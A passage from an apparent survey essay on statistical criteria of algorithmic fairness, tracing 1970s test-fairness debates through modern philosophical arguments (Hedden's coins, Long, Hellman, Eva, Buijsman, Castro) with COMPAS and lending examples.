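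Cole used invented cases to show how much depended on the choice of criterion. In one, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The test predicts performance in the same way for both groups, so it is unbiased by Cleary's definition, but minority applicants have lower scores on average. About 31% of them would succeed if given a place, compared with 50% of majority applicants.

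| Idea of fairness | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Selection in proportion to success (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chances for those who would succeed (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| A bonus for minority applicants (Darlington) | 20% | 20% |

Under Cole's assumptions, the policy in the top row gives a minority applicant who would succeed about a 10% chance of a place, and a majority applicant who would succeed a chance of more than a third. Her own policy gives both a 32% chance. She thought that selecting on predicted performance served the institution, which wants few failures, and that her criterion served the applicants. The difference is greatest when a test works badly for one group. Selecting on predicted performance then tends to admit fewer of that group's members, whereas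 Cole's criterion can require the college to admit more of them, so the college bears the consequences of its poor test.

Richard Darlington, whose 1971 proof anticipated the theorems of 2016, made the conflict visible by turning the definitions into formulas about correlations. Suppose that group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with later performance, and that test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance. The definitions then disagree about how strongly group membership may correlate with test scores:

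- Cleary's definition gives 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4.
- Thorndike's gives 0.2.
- A definition that Cole's criterion also satisfies gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- A version of demographic parity gives 0.

Cleary's, Thorndike's and Cole's criteria agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or group membership is uncorrelated with performance. As the test predicts performance less accurately, scores can differ more between groups under Cleary's formula and less under Cole's.

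Darlington concluded that colleges should stop looking for a "culturally fair" test and state openly how much predicted performance they would give up to admit a minority applicant. The bottom row of Cole's table shows what one such bonus would do. Others came to think that the definitions contained moral positions. Thorndike wrote in 1974 that "one's value system is deeply involved" in judging whether a use of a test is fair, and Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models". Also in 1976, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt connected the definitions with ethical theories. An individualist thinks each place should go to the person with the best predicted performance, which fits Cleary's definition. Someone who believes in proportional representation thinks each group has a claim to a share of the places.

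This research largely stopped after a special issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement* in March 1976. By then some of its leading contributors doubted that any such statistic could work. Petersen and Novick argued that parity criteria could sanction the discrimination they were supposed to correct, and Novick and others thought that the criteria obscured the real problem of finding a rational basis for compensating disadvantaged people. That was a political problem, and neither Congress nor the courts resolved it clearly. Researchers put more of their effort into the more tractable task of finding individual test questions that people of equal ability answer differently depending on their group. They usually measured ability by the score on the whole test, so this method could find a question that differed from the rest but not a bias that affected them all.

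Cole and Zieky (2001), in *The New Faces of Fairness*, found that decades of research had produced no agreed way to tell whether a test is fair. In an earlier paper for the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, Cole had argued that no single number could represent fairness, because fairness depends on what someone infers from a score. For example, scores might be fair evidence that one group is less prepared for college today, but they would be unfair evidence that the group is less able to learn.

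### Two views of what the records show

Thorndike had also noticed that the earlier debate assumed the measure of later performance was itself accurate and unbiased. If teachers mark one group too harshly, a test that perfectly predicts those marks will be unfair in the same way.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, built their theory around this assumption. They distinguish the quality a decision maker cares about, which they call a construct, from the record used in its place. A college may want applicants with grit but have only their answers to a questionnaire. A parole board may want to know a prisoner's propensity to commit crime but have only his family's criminal history. No one can observe the construct directly, so a model's designer has to assume something about how the records relate to it.

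Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, or worldviews. "What you see is what you get" means that the records accurately, or nearly accurately, preserve the real differences between people. "We're all equal" means that the groups are alike, on the whole, in the quality that matters. Under this assumption, if the groups' records differ, the process that produced the records must have treated the groups differently.

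The worldviews support different mechanisms. If the records are faithful, people with similar records really are similar, so giving them similar decisions treats similar people alike. Forcing the groups' rates to match would then treat some similar people differently. If the groups are alike and the records are distorted, matching the rates corrects for the distortion between groups, while giving similar decisions for similar records carries it into the decisions.

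Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, use the example of two groups that commit the same number of new crimes but face different chances of arrest. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 people in every 100 reoffend in both groups, and that the police arrest 50 of the 60 in one group and 30 of the 60 in the other. A model that predicted arrests perfectly would flag 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. It would fail demographic parity but meet equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration, because it makes no mistakes about arrests. Yet it would flag 83% of the people who reoffend in the first group and only 50% in the second.

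Yeom and Tschantz suggest that a model should not amplify disparities, meaning that the gap between groups in its output should be no larger than the real gap in the construct. If the groups are equal, the real gap is zero, so this rule requires demographic parity. If the records are accurate, equalised odds is enough to satisfy the rule. A group with base rate p has a flag rate of TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR is the detection rate and FPR the false positive rate. Equalised odds makes both rates the same for each group, so the gap in flag rates is (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates, which can't be larger than the gap in base rates.

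Predictive parity does not provide this protection. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS was about equally precise for black and white defendants, but the gap between the groups was 24 percentage points in flag rates and only 12 in rearrest rates. So even someone who trusts the arrest records completely could say that COMPAS, at ProPublica's cut-off, exaggerated the difference between the groups.

The two worldviews leave out a case that is probably common, in which groups differ, but by less than they do in the records. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other reoffend, and the recorded rates are 50% and 30%, both assumptions are false. Demographic parity would erase the real difference of 10 points, and any criterion that uses the records would include another 10 points that aren't real. A designer would have to estimate how much the records distort the difference, which is much harder than picking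 a worldview.

"We're all equal" can also express a moral decision rather than a factual belief. A college may accept that applicants from poor schools are less well prepared and still refuse to hold this against them, since they did not choose their schools. Better data could disprove the belief that the groups are equally prepared, but would have no bearing on the college's decision. It helps to ask anyone who invokes the worldview which they mean.

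### The moral choices inside a group criterion

Assumptions about the data are only part of what a criterion contains. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Zurich, includes a framework written with three colleagues that breaks group criteria down into four choices:

- how much good or harm each combination of decision and outcome does to a person;
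- which groups to compare;
- which feature, if any, gives some people a different claim from others (the "claim differentiator");
- what makes a distribution just, such as equality, the best possible position for the worst-off group, or a minimum for every group.

Each familiar criterion is one combination of these choices. The criteria differ mainly in the claim differentiator, and all of them define a just distribution as an equal one, as *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) also observes.

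A well-known drawback of equality is that it can be achieved by making the better-off worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. The invented lender could have done this by wrongly flagging another 240 reliable payers in group B. Under a rule that gives priority to the worst-off group, this would not count as an improvement, because it does nothing for group A.

Deciding who has a claim also doesn't settle whether people with the same claim should end up with the same amount. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) points out that someone could believe people deserve rewards according to their contributions and then, among people who have contributed equally, seek the best result for the worst-off group.

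The standard criteria also make a simple assumption about benefit. Demographic parity, for instance, counts a favourable decision as equally good for everyone who gets it. Baumann and colleagues use a hypothetical cancer drug to show what can go wrong. All the patients will die within a year, and the drug makes that year better unless it causes side effects. An untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 healthy years, while a treated patient loses 0.8 with side effects and nothing without them. Treatment is therefore worthwhile only for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. The developers tested the drug on too few minority patients, who suffer side effects more often, so a hospital following this rule would treat a smaller share of them.

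Demographic parity would require the hospital to close the gap in treatment rates. The hospital might give the drug to minority patients who have a 30% chance of avoiding side effects and can expect to lose 0.56 healthy years with treatment, compared with 0.4 without it. It might also withhold the drug from majority patients who would benefit. Both changes make patients worse off. The rule of doing as well as possible for the worst-off group avoids this because it depends on patients' outcomes rather than on how many of them get the drug.

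The example depends on its numbers, including someone's judgement that a year with side effects is twice as bad as a year of untreated cancer. The framework makes such judgements visible but provides no method for making them. It also compares groups by their average position, and a policy could raise the average of the worst-off group by helping its richest members and harming its poorest. Anyone who cares about groups only because badly off people belong to them would need a different calculation.

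### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same proportion of all the members of each group. It assumes that no fact about the people in a group can justify a different flag rate. The criterion therefore doesn't use the outcome label, so bias in arrests or grades can't affect whether a model passes. People who distrust those records are drawn to it mainly for this reason.

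The criterion also ignores real differences. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy*, gives the example of sex and reoffending. If men reoffend more often than women, a model that flags equal shares of both could keep women in prison longer even though they are less likely to reoffend. Few people would call that fair to women, and it is hard to attribute the whole difference to policing.

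Demographic parity makes most sense where there is reason to think the groups are alike, or where representation matters in itself. A city might want a police force that resembles its population, regardless of what the entrance test predicts. Cole called this the quota model and noted that it puts other values above later performance.

A modified version, conditional demographic parity, requires equal rates only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect. Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, connects it with desert, the idea that people should get what their own efforts have earned. A parole model might consider prior convictions but not the education of a prisoner's parents, however well this predicts reoffending. It is hard to say which factors are legitimate. Prior convictions reflect both what a person did and how heavily the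 police patrolled their neighbourhood, so a committee that treats them as legitimate has taken a view about both.

### Equalised odds

Equalised odds compares people who have the same outcome, such as the reliable payers in each group. The criterion still distributes the decision, but a person's outcome now determines whether they have a claim to it. A higher flag rate for one group is acceptable if a larger share of its members have the outcome.

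One can defend this as a principle of desert. An applicant who would do well in the job deserves a fair chance of getting it, and her group's average should not reduce that chance. But an outcome is often a poor guide to what someone deserves. If one borrower misses a payment because he gambled away his wages and another because his employer went bankrupt, the criterion treats them alike, because the outcome label is the same for both. Luck egalitarians would want to distinguish them, since they hold that inequalities are just if they result from people's choices but not if they result from their circumstances.

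The criterion also leaves out how people became qualified. Suppose one group has worse schools, so fewer of its members could now cope with a university course. Giving equal chances to everyone who could cope does nothing for those who could have coped if they had gone to better schools. Some philosophers think that equality of opportunity requires only fair competition between people as they now are, while others think it requires a fair chance to become qualified. The statistical criterion called "equality of opportunity" captures at most the first idea. Baumann and colleagues also question its use for loans, because it covers only people who would repay, although a loan can seriously harm someone who can't.

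Equalised odds depends heavily on accurate data because it sorts people by their recorded outcomes. In the example of unequal arrests, the 30 people per 100 who reoffended but were not arrested are recorded as not reoffending. Their group's false positive rate therefore includes them along with the people who did not reoffend, which makes it a poor measure of how the model treats people who did not reoffend.

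### Predictive parity and calibration

Predictive parity and calibration compare people who received the same flag or score from the model. Both assume that a difference in predicted risk justifies a difference in treatment, whatever the source of the risk. In 1966, the industrial psychologist Robert Guion stated this idea for hiring, defining unfair discrimination as giving people with equal probabilities of success unequal probabilities of being hired. He recognised that an employer can see whether someone succeeds but not how probable their success was.

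In Baumann's framework, predictive parity looks odd as a theory of justice, because it makes a person's claim depend on the decision that the model has already made. It can still protect people. For example, if a loan harms borrowers who fail to repay, equal precision means that borrowers in each group run the same risk of that harm. It does not protect applicants whom the lender refused.

Leben looks for the moral basis of this view in the designer's intentions. He suggests that designers of risk models aim to classify people correctly and, on one view, are responsible for accuracy but not for unequal errors that they foresee but don't intend. Police make a similar argument when they say they go where the crime is. The argument is not very convincing from the position of a prisoner who would not have reoffended, since he serves the extra months whether or not anyone intended the unequal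 errors.

Leben also describes a libertarian argument that a model need not correct inequalities that existed before it, as long as it does not enlarge them. He tests this on a hypothetical parole model for 600 white and 200 black prisoners, of whom 48% and 70% reoffend. The model flags half of each group, and 90% of the flags are right in each, so it meets both demographic parity and predictive parity. But it wrongly flags 10% of the white prisoners who would not reoffend and 17% of the black ones. This gap of 7 percentage points is much smaller than the 22-point gap between the base rates. Leben's formula, however, measures disparity as a ratio, which is 1.7 for false positives and 1.4 for base rates, so by that measure the model has enlarged the inequality. A libertarian therefore has to say which comparison matters before applying the principle.

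Calibration requires little information about individuals. The lender could give everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2. These scores would be perfectly calibrated within groups, even though the lender ignored everything it knew about each borrower except their group. A careful payer in group A could not distinguish herself from the rest. Calibration also cannot reveal a faulty label, because it checks scores only against that label.

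One might object that the lender would not be treating people as individuals. Binns describes this as a popular account of why discrimination is wrong, but notes the philosopher Frederick Schauer's reply that every prediction generalises. An employer who replaces a rule about smokers with an aptitude test still judges each applicant by how people with the same score have performed. If Schauer is right, the objection must be that the lender generalises more crudely than it needs to, or that it should not generalise from group membership.

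### Individual fairness and its measure of similarity

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a model should treat similar people similarly, without reference to groups. In Friedler and colleagues' version, if the distance between two people is no more than ε, the distance between the decisions about them must be no more than ε′. The comparison is between any two people, the good at stake is the decision, and only a difference relevant to the task can justify treating them differently.

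The principle sets no rule for treating people who are far apart. A court that detained every defendant would satisfy it, as would one that released them all. So it is at best one part of fairness, and what it requires depends almost entirely on how one measures the distance between people.

Suppose two applicants both score 1,200 on a college entrance test, one of them after years of private tutoring. Their scores are identical, but a college that cares about how much they will learn may think the applicant without tutoring has more potential, and so not consider them similar. Data can't determine whether the college should care about potential or present knowledge. If it chooses potential, it also has to assume something about how far the test scores misrepresent that potential.

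For this reason, individual fairness is less of an alternative to group criteria than it seems. Thorndike thought fairness based on individuals' predicted scores would always conflict with fairness based on group results. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Binns replies that the important difference is between worldviews. A designer who trusts the records can take the distances between them at face value or require equal calibration across groups. A designer who thinks the test underrates applicants from poor schools by 100 points can treat a score of 1,100 from a poor school as equal to 1,200 from a rich one. Treating similar people similarly will then also bring the groups' admission rates closer together.

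Binns is right that many apparent conflicts come from combining a measure of similarity based on one worldview with a group criterion based on another. Some conflict remains, though, if a college believes its test is accurate but wants equal admission rates for the sake of representation, because it would then have to treat some similar applicants differently. The 100 points are also an average, so an applicant at a poor school whose parents paid for a tutor gets them too, and only more information about individuals could prevent that.

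### The same error in different uses

None of these criteria measures how bad an error is, because a flag matters morally only once someone acts on it. The Fairness Tree relies on a distinction between punitive and assistive uses. Leben connects this distinction with the idea of compensation, which concerns the people a model makes worse off.

In Broward County, which group has the stronger complaint can depend on what the flags are used for, even if the counts stay the same. When a flag counts towards detention, black defendants have the stronger complaint, because they had the higher false positive rate. If the county had used the same flags to offer housing or drug treatment, white defendants might have had the stronger complaint. They had the higher false negative rate, so those who needed help would have missed it more often.

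Leben mentions the objection that sorting uses in this way permits any amount of inequality in benefits. A parole model could mistakenly release far more dangerous prisoners of one race than of another and still pass.

When there isn't enough assistance for everyone, a false positive can harm people who are not selected. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Baumann and colleagues helped to build a model that predicts which people facing eviction are likely to become homeless, so that the county can offer them help with their rent before they ask for it. In tests, it found 28% of the people whom the existing process overlooked and who later became homeless. The model now produces a list of about 30 names a week. A false positive here is someone who is offered money but would have kept his home without it. The offer doesn't harm him, but his place on the list could have gone to someone who will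 lose her home. Her loss is part of the harm done by the false positive, but the false positive rate leaves her out because it counts only people who would have stayed housed.

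## Can philosophical argument single out the right criterion?

Although every criterion rests on moral assumptions, the choice between them isn't necessarily a matter of taste. Several philosophers think that argument can settle at least part of it. They usually look for counterexamples. For example, a single clearly fair predictor with unequal false positive rates would refute the claim that fairness always requires those rates to be equal.

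### Hedden's coins and rooms

The best-known counterexample comes from Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). In it, each person gets a biased coin at random, labelled with its exact chance of landing heads, and is then sent at random to room A or room B. Each person will toss their coin once, and the task is to predict who will get heads. The obvious predictor uses the number on each person's label as their score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. This method ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

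Hedden then picks one way the people might end up divided. Room A has 12 people with a 0.75 coin and 8 with a 0.125 coin. Room B has 10 people with a 0.6 coin and 10 with a 0.4 coin. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (people who get heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
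| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision of "heads" predictions | 75% | 60% |
| Precision of "tails" predictions | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

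Each row below the base rate matches a criterion that requires the two rooms to have the same figure. The rooms differ on all ten, so all ten criteria fail, and only calibration within groups holds. The failures come from the mix of coins. Room A has mostly easy cases and room B has hard ones, so the same method makes twice as many mistakes in room B. The impossibility theorems can't explain the failures, because the base rates are equal.

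Hedden's argument then runs:

1. If fairness requires a criterion, no perfectly fair predictor violates it.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair.
3. The coin predictor violates the ten criteria in the table.
4. So fairness requires none of the ten.

The third line is arithmetic, and the first follows from what it means for fairness to require something of every predictor. The second line contains the moral claim. Hedden limits it to unfairness to people because of the group they belong to, and he is judging the predictions, not what people do with them. One might object that a prediction about a coin can't be unfair because nothing depends on it. Hedden replies that anyone who makes this objection already grants that the predictor is fair, and that attaching prizes or penalties to the predictions would not make them unfair to either room.

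The second line of argument is persuasive in the case of coins. A person in room B is more likely to receive a wrong prediction, but only because of their coin, which would be just as hard to predict in the other room.

The example doesn't count against calibration, but it doesn't prove that fairness requires it either. Hedden argues for calibration separately, on the grounds that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone, though Lily Hu denies that calibration achieves even this. Hedden also considers a case in which the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that each coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and each coin in room B a 0.3 chance. Calibrated scores then have to depend on the room. Anyone who thinks that fairness requires calibration and also forbids using group membership must give up either the requirement or the ban, and Hedden is inclined to give up the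 ban.

### Predictions from other people's data

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that a coin's label describes that coin alone. One can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a court cannot repeatedly release a defendant to measure their risk of reoffending, so the developers of COMPAS had to use data about other defendants.

They think this difference matters morally. Suppose one car insurer sets a driver's premium from her own accident record, and another sets it from the accidents of people of her age and sex. Many philosophers hold that people have a right to be treated as individuals, and the second insurer seems to infringe it. The right isn't absolute, since a doctor in an emergency may rely on statistics about similar patients. But if predictions from other people's data need a justification, it may come with conditions, one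 of which might be that mistakes do proportionate harm to each group. Equalised odds might ensure this. The coin example can't rule this out, because the coin predictor uses nobody else's data.

A variation in Hedden's paper seems to answer this objection. In it, any well-calibrated predictor of reoffending scores people who are randomly assigned to two rooms. The predictor may have been trained on data from thousands of other people, and injustice may have shaped the facts it uses. Its error rates can still differ between the rooms, yet it doesn't seem to wrong anyone because of their room.

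The positive argument also has a gap. If a court judges a defendant by other people's records, the defendant has the same complaint whether or not mistakes are equally common in another group. It is therefore unclear why equal error rates would help to justify the practice. Viganò and colleagues say the harm must be proportionate but leave open what that means.

### Whose risk do the error rates measure?

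Long argues against equal false positive rates. He imagines a teacher who marks papers from two sections of a course, with 30 students in each. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. When the teacher gives a B, she is right 80% of the time in both sections. She gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them by mistake, and 20 Bs in section 2, 4 of them by mistake. So she gives a B to 10% of the papers that deserve an A in section 1 (2 of 20) and to 40% of those in section 2 (4 of 10). Filbert, who wrote one of those 4 papers, complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade.

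Long thinks Filbert is confused. The teacher marks both sections in the same way, so Filbert would have run the same risk in section 1 and has no reason to wish he had been there. Long argues that if the members of a group have no reason to prefer being in the other group, they can't complain of unfairness between the groups. In a variation, the teacher marks section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs there, of which only 75% are right. The false positive rate is still much lower in section 1, at 15%, but Filbert should now be glad to be in section 2.

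This argument depends on why the rates differ. If the A papers in the two sections were equally good, a teacher who ignored the sections would mark down about the same share of them in each. So either she is harsher on section 2, in which case Filbert should want to move, or the A papers in section 2 look more like B papers. Long stipulates that she marks both sections the same way, which leaves the second explanation. Filbert's paper would then have looked like a B paper in either section.

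For loans or bail, the equivalent is that reliable people in one group look riskier on paper than reliable people in another. Grant, who defends equalised odds, considers this unfair in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Grant's idea of "evidentiary unfairness": disadvantaged people tend to have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor person who would repay a loan has trouble showing it.

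Long and Grant describe the same borrower on the basis of different facts. She runs the same risk of a mistake as anyone else with her score, given what the lender knows, but a higher risk than a reliable borrower from a richer group, given that she will repay.

Long argues for judging fairness by what the lender knows. If a lender knew who was reliable and had to refuse some of them, a fair lottery would give each the same chance. But a lender who doesn't know can only equalise those chances by applying different thresholds to people with the same estimated risk, which may increase the total harm from mistakes. This is a strong objection to equalised odds as a remedy. The invented lender equalised its false positive rates by flagging people at random, which didn't help reliable payers show that they were reliable. But the objection doesn't show that Grant's complaint is mistaken, because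 a person can suffer an unfairness that the lender has no good way to remove.

In Long's own view, fairness depends on thresholds that give proper weight to the harm of each mistake. Suppose a score of 8 means an 80% risk of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black ones. A judge who detains everyone with an 8 accepts a 40% chance of needlessly detaining a black defendant but only a 20% chance for a white one. Calibration prevents this hidden double standard. But Long thinks a higher threshold for black defendants may be justified if detention harms them more, whatever the base rates.

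### Error ratios and equal care

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) starts from the balance between false positives and false negatives. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Airport security staff, by contrast, search many harmless passengers to avoid missing one terrorist. Each policy reflects a judgement about how bad each mistake is, and Hellman argues that it would be unfair to strike one balance for black people and another for white people.

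COMPAS seems to do this. By ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for black defendants and half the false negative rate for white defendants. But Hellman warns that this appearance is misleading, because the ratio between the two rates also depends on who is in each group. The invented lender used a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, so it gave the two mistakes the same relative weight in both groups. Yet its false positive rate was equal to its false negative rate in group A and a quarter of it in group B.

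Hellman concludes that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives suggests unfairness but is not itself unfair. It is a reason to check whether the data are biased or whether the tool compounds an earlier injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King hold a similar view. They think fairness requires a decision maker to care equally about each group, and they treat a difference in this ratio as prima facie evidence of unfairness. As the lender's figures show, this evidence is weak until one knows how risk is distributed in each group.

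Hellman also denies that predictive parity is a good measure of fair treatment, since it concerns what to believe about people, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. Her example is an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Before calling the exam unfair to men, we would want to know whether it grades them too low or too high. Inaccuracy can indeed benefit a group, but belief and action are hard to separate when an official acts on a score, as in Long's example of the judge.

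### Must scores be calibrated?

Critics of equal error rates usually keep calibration as a requirement. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen questions this in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, which sets out three claims that can't all be true:

- A lack of calibration is an unfair bias in sentencing.
- A lack of calibration is not an unfair bias in job markets.
- Sentencing and job markets do not differ in this respect.

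An invented example shows why the claim about job markets is plausible. Suppose that 50% of applicants from one group and 20% from another are competent, and that an aptitude test passes 80% of the competent applicants and 20% of the others in each group. The test meets equalised odds, but 80% of those who pass in the first group are competent, compared with 50% in the second. To have equally strong evidence of competence for both groups, an employer would have to demand more of applicants from the second, and many people would call that discrimination.

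Lippert-Rasmussen is confident that we should judge algorithms as we judge hiring, but less sure which claim to reject. He suggests there and in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* that a lack of calibration may sometimes be acceptable when it results from different base rates. A defender of calibration could reply that there are other reasons to forbid separate standards in hiring, such as the stigma they would create. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that other considerations can outweigh calibration.

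Benjamin Eva proposes a different criterion, base rate tracking, which requires the gap between two groups' average scores to equal the gap between their base rates. The reason is that a predictor should treat groups differently only to the extent that they are relevantly different, as Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*. Hedden's example does not count against this criterion, because the average score in each room is 0.5, the same as the base rate.

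Any predictor that is calibrated within groups also tracks base rates, but the reverse is not true. If two thirds of one group and one third of another reoffend, a model could give everyone in the first group a score of 5/6 and everyone in the second a score of 1/2. Both scores are too high by 1/6, so the model is not calibrated, but it tracks base rates because the difference between the scores equals the difference between the base rates.

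COMPAS would fail a version of this test that used ProPublica's flags instead of scores, because flag rates differed more between the races than rearrest rates did. *Reevaluating COMPAS* also examines the software by Eva's criterion, which critics can use to object without relying on equal error rates.

Stewart and colleagues prove in a few lines that base rate tracking still conflicts with equalised odds. Let p be a group's base rate, F the average score of people without the outcome, and M the average amount by which people with the outcome score below 1.

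1. The group's average score is (1 − p) × F + p × (1 − M).
2. Subtracting the base rate p leaves F − p × (F + M).
3. Base rate tracking requires this quantity to be the same in both groups. Equalised odds for scores requires F and M to be the same.
4. If the base rates differ, all this is possible only if F + M is zero, which means perfect prediction.

Comparing ratios instead of differences gives the same result. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) have since found another weakened form of calibration, Spanning, that equalised odds does not rule out in this way.

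The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the intuition behind Eva's view. At airports, everyone's bags are scanned even though passengers pose different risks, and many people think this equal treatment makes the procedure fair. Terrible predictions can also easily satisfy base rate tracking. The invented lender could give a score of 1 to 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, all of whom reliably pay on time, and 0 to everyone else. The average scores would still match the base rates. Passing the test is therefore little evidence of fairness, though fairness may still require base rate tracking, as Eva claims.

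### Invented groups and real ones

Rooms and course sections have no history of oppression, and philosophers disagree about whether we can learn anything about race or sex from such groups. Hedden himself notes that a room doesn't influence a person's coin, while race can influence the arrests, income and address that a model uses. He defends the simplification because it avoids arguments about which features a predictor should use. One case in which a fair predictor violates a criterion is also enough to show that fairness doesn't always require that criterion.

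But some claims about fairness apply only to certain groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lazar and Stone's view that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for an advantaged group. They say their reasons depend on actual injustice and do not hold "in every logically possible world". The coin example can't refute a claim like this, because neither room is disadvantaged and nobody could improve the predictions.

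The disagreement is clearer if we change the example. Suppose the building's owners have been filing down the coins in room B for years, making their flips harder to predict, and that everyone wrongly predicted to get heads pays a fine. People in room B then pay more undeserved fines because of what the owners did. Someone with Hedden's view could say that the filing and the fines are unjust but the predictor is still fair. Lazar and Stone would say that anyone who keeps using the predictor, when a better one is available at a reasonable cost, reinforces the injustice.

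To set aside some of the differences between real groups, Beigang suggests matching people who are alike in every respect except their group, then checking whether predictive parity and equalised odds hold among the matched people. If the matching also makes the base rates equal, the two criteria no longer have to conflict. Hedden's rooms are not a counterexample to this proposal either, because nobody in room A has the same coin as anyone in room B, so no one can be matched.

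Deciding what to match on is difficult. An auditor who matches black and white borrowers by income misses any unfairness that works through income, and some philosophers deny that one can separate race from traits like income.

Other writers use realistic cases to argue that statistics don't capture everything that matters to fairness. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that seem morally different even though both have unequal error rates for different racial groups. Causal criteria don't explain the difference, because race affects the output of both algorithms.

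The dispute over method matters less in practice than one might expect, because Hedden accepts that a violated criterion can be evidence of unfairness. This is especially plausible for large groups, since random assignment would almost never make two groups of thousands as different as the rooms in his example. He also accepts that a fair predictor can have unjust effects. He compares it to a congestion charge that burdens poor people most, where the best solution may be to keep the charge and cut their taxes. Similarly, a state could keep an accurate predictor and reform its bail rules, but a company that sells the predictor can't change those rules. Hedden thinks that when nobody will make such changes, there is sometimes good reason to modify or abandon even a fair predictor.

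### Choosing with a theory of justice

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, starts from the American philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice and works towards a criterion. Rawls held that everyone should have equal basic liberties. He also held that inequalities must be attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and that they must be to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. He called this last condition the difference principle and gave equality of opportunity priority over it.

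Where a model controls access to positions in society, such as jobs or university places, Buijsman recommends demographic parity, usually in its conditional form. He assumes that talent is equally distributed between groups. For other decisions he would use the difference principle. Under this principle, a designer should find out which kind of mistake most affects people's welfare and focus on the criterion that measures that mistake. Giving up accuracy to satisfy the criterion is then right if it makes the worst-off better off.

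Buijsman's main example is lending, where a false positive is a loan that the borrower can't repay. He discusses an experiment in which Zou and Khern-am nuai used data on mortgage applications to train a fairer model. The gap in approval rates fell from 17.4 percentage points to about 1.5, and the number of black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494. But their average loan fell from about $258,000 to $164,000, and the overall false positive rate rose by 362%. The fairer model comes much closer to demographic parity. Under the difference principle, however, it is better only if the additional good loans help black borrowers more than the additional bad loans harm them, and he thinks the net effect may well have been harmful.

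For a model that diagnoses cancer, he expects false negatives to do more damage, as long as doctors confirm a positive result before starting treatment. He would therefore try to equalise the false negative rates.

This method gives reasons that a bank or hospital could state and others could challenge. But the step from the difference principle to equal error rates is doubtful, because the principle concerns how well off the worst-off are, while equal error rates compare groups. A bank could equalise its false positive rates by making more bad loans to the better-off group, which would help nobody. The bank would have to check the effect on welfare separately, and if it could do that reliably, it could choose the model with the best effect. The criterion is therefore useful mainly when the bank lacks reliable estimates of that effect. Buijsman admits that this is often the case, since the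 long-term effects of a model are hard to predict and no measure of welfare suits every case.

Followers of Rawls could also reach different answers, because the worst-off people in a hospital might be the sickest patients or the poorest. Buijsman chooses the poorest because Rawls was concerned with society as a whole. He also grants that health care might belong under equality of opportunity, in which case a parity criterion would replace equal false negative rates.

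People who reject Rawls need another starting point. Zhang (2022), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, uses relational equality, the ideal of a society whose members relate to one another as equals, and argues that equal accuracy is not enough for equal justice. To avoid relying on one theory, Loi and Christen score each model on six moral principles and weight the scores by the probability that each principle is true. Buijsman objects that there is no principled way to set the weights. He adds that choosing between moral theories in general may be harder than deciding which mistake is worse in a particular case.

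### Applying an unfair rule fairly

Castro argues in *Just Machines* that the usual criteria measure only formal fairness, the equal and impartial application of a rule. He holds that formal fairness is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding wrongful bias against a protected group.

Like Long with his cash programme, he argues that unequal false positive rates can be fair when a flag brings a benefit, in his example free anger management counselling. He also imagines a court where male defendants are more likely than female defendants to commit violent crimes on bail. The court equalises the false positive rates by setting a lower bar for detaining women, so some women are jailed to make up for the behaviour of men.

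Castro makes the same case against calibration. A model calibrated to rearrest can carry biased policing into its scores, as in the earlier example of unequal arrests. A model that corrected for the bias would be fairer, but it would not be calibrated to rearrest, because the police would rearrest a larger share of black defendants than of white defendants with the same low score.

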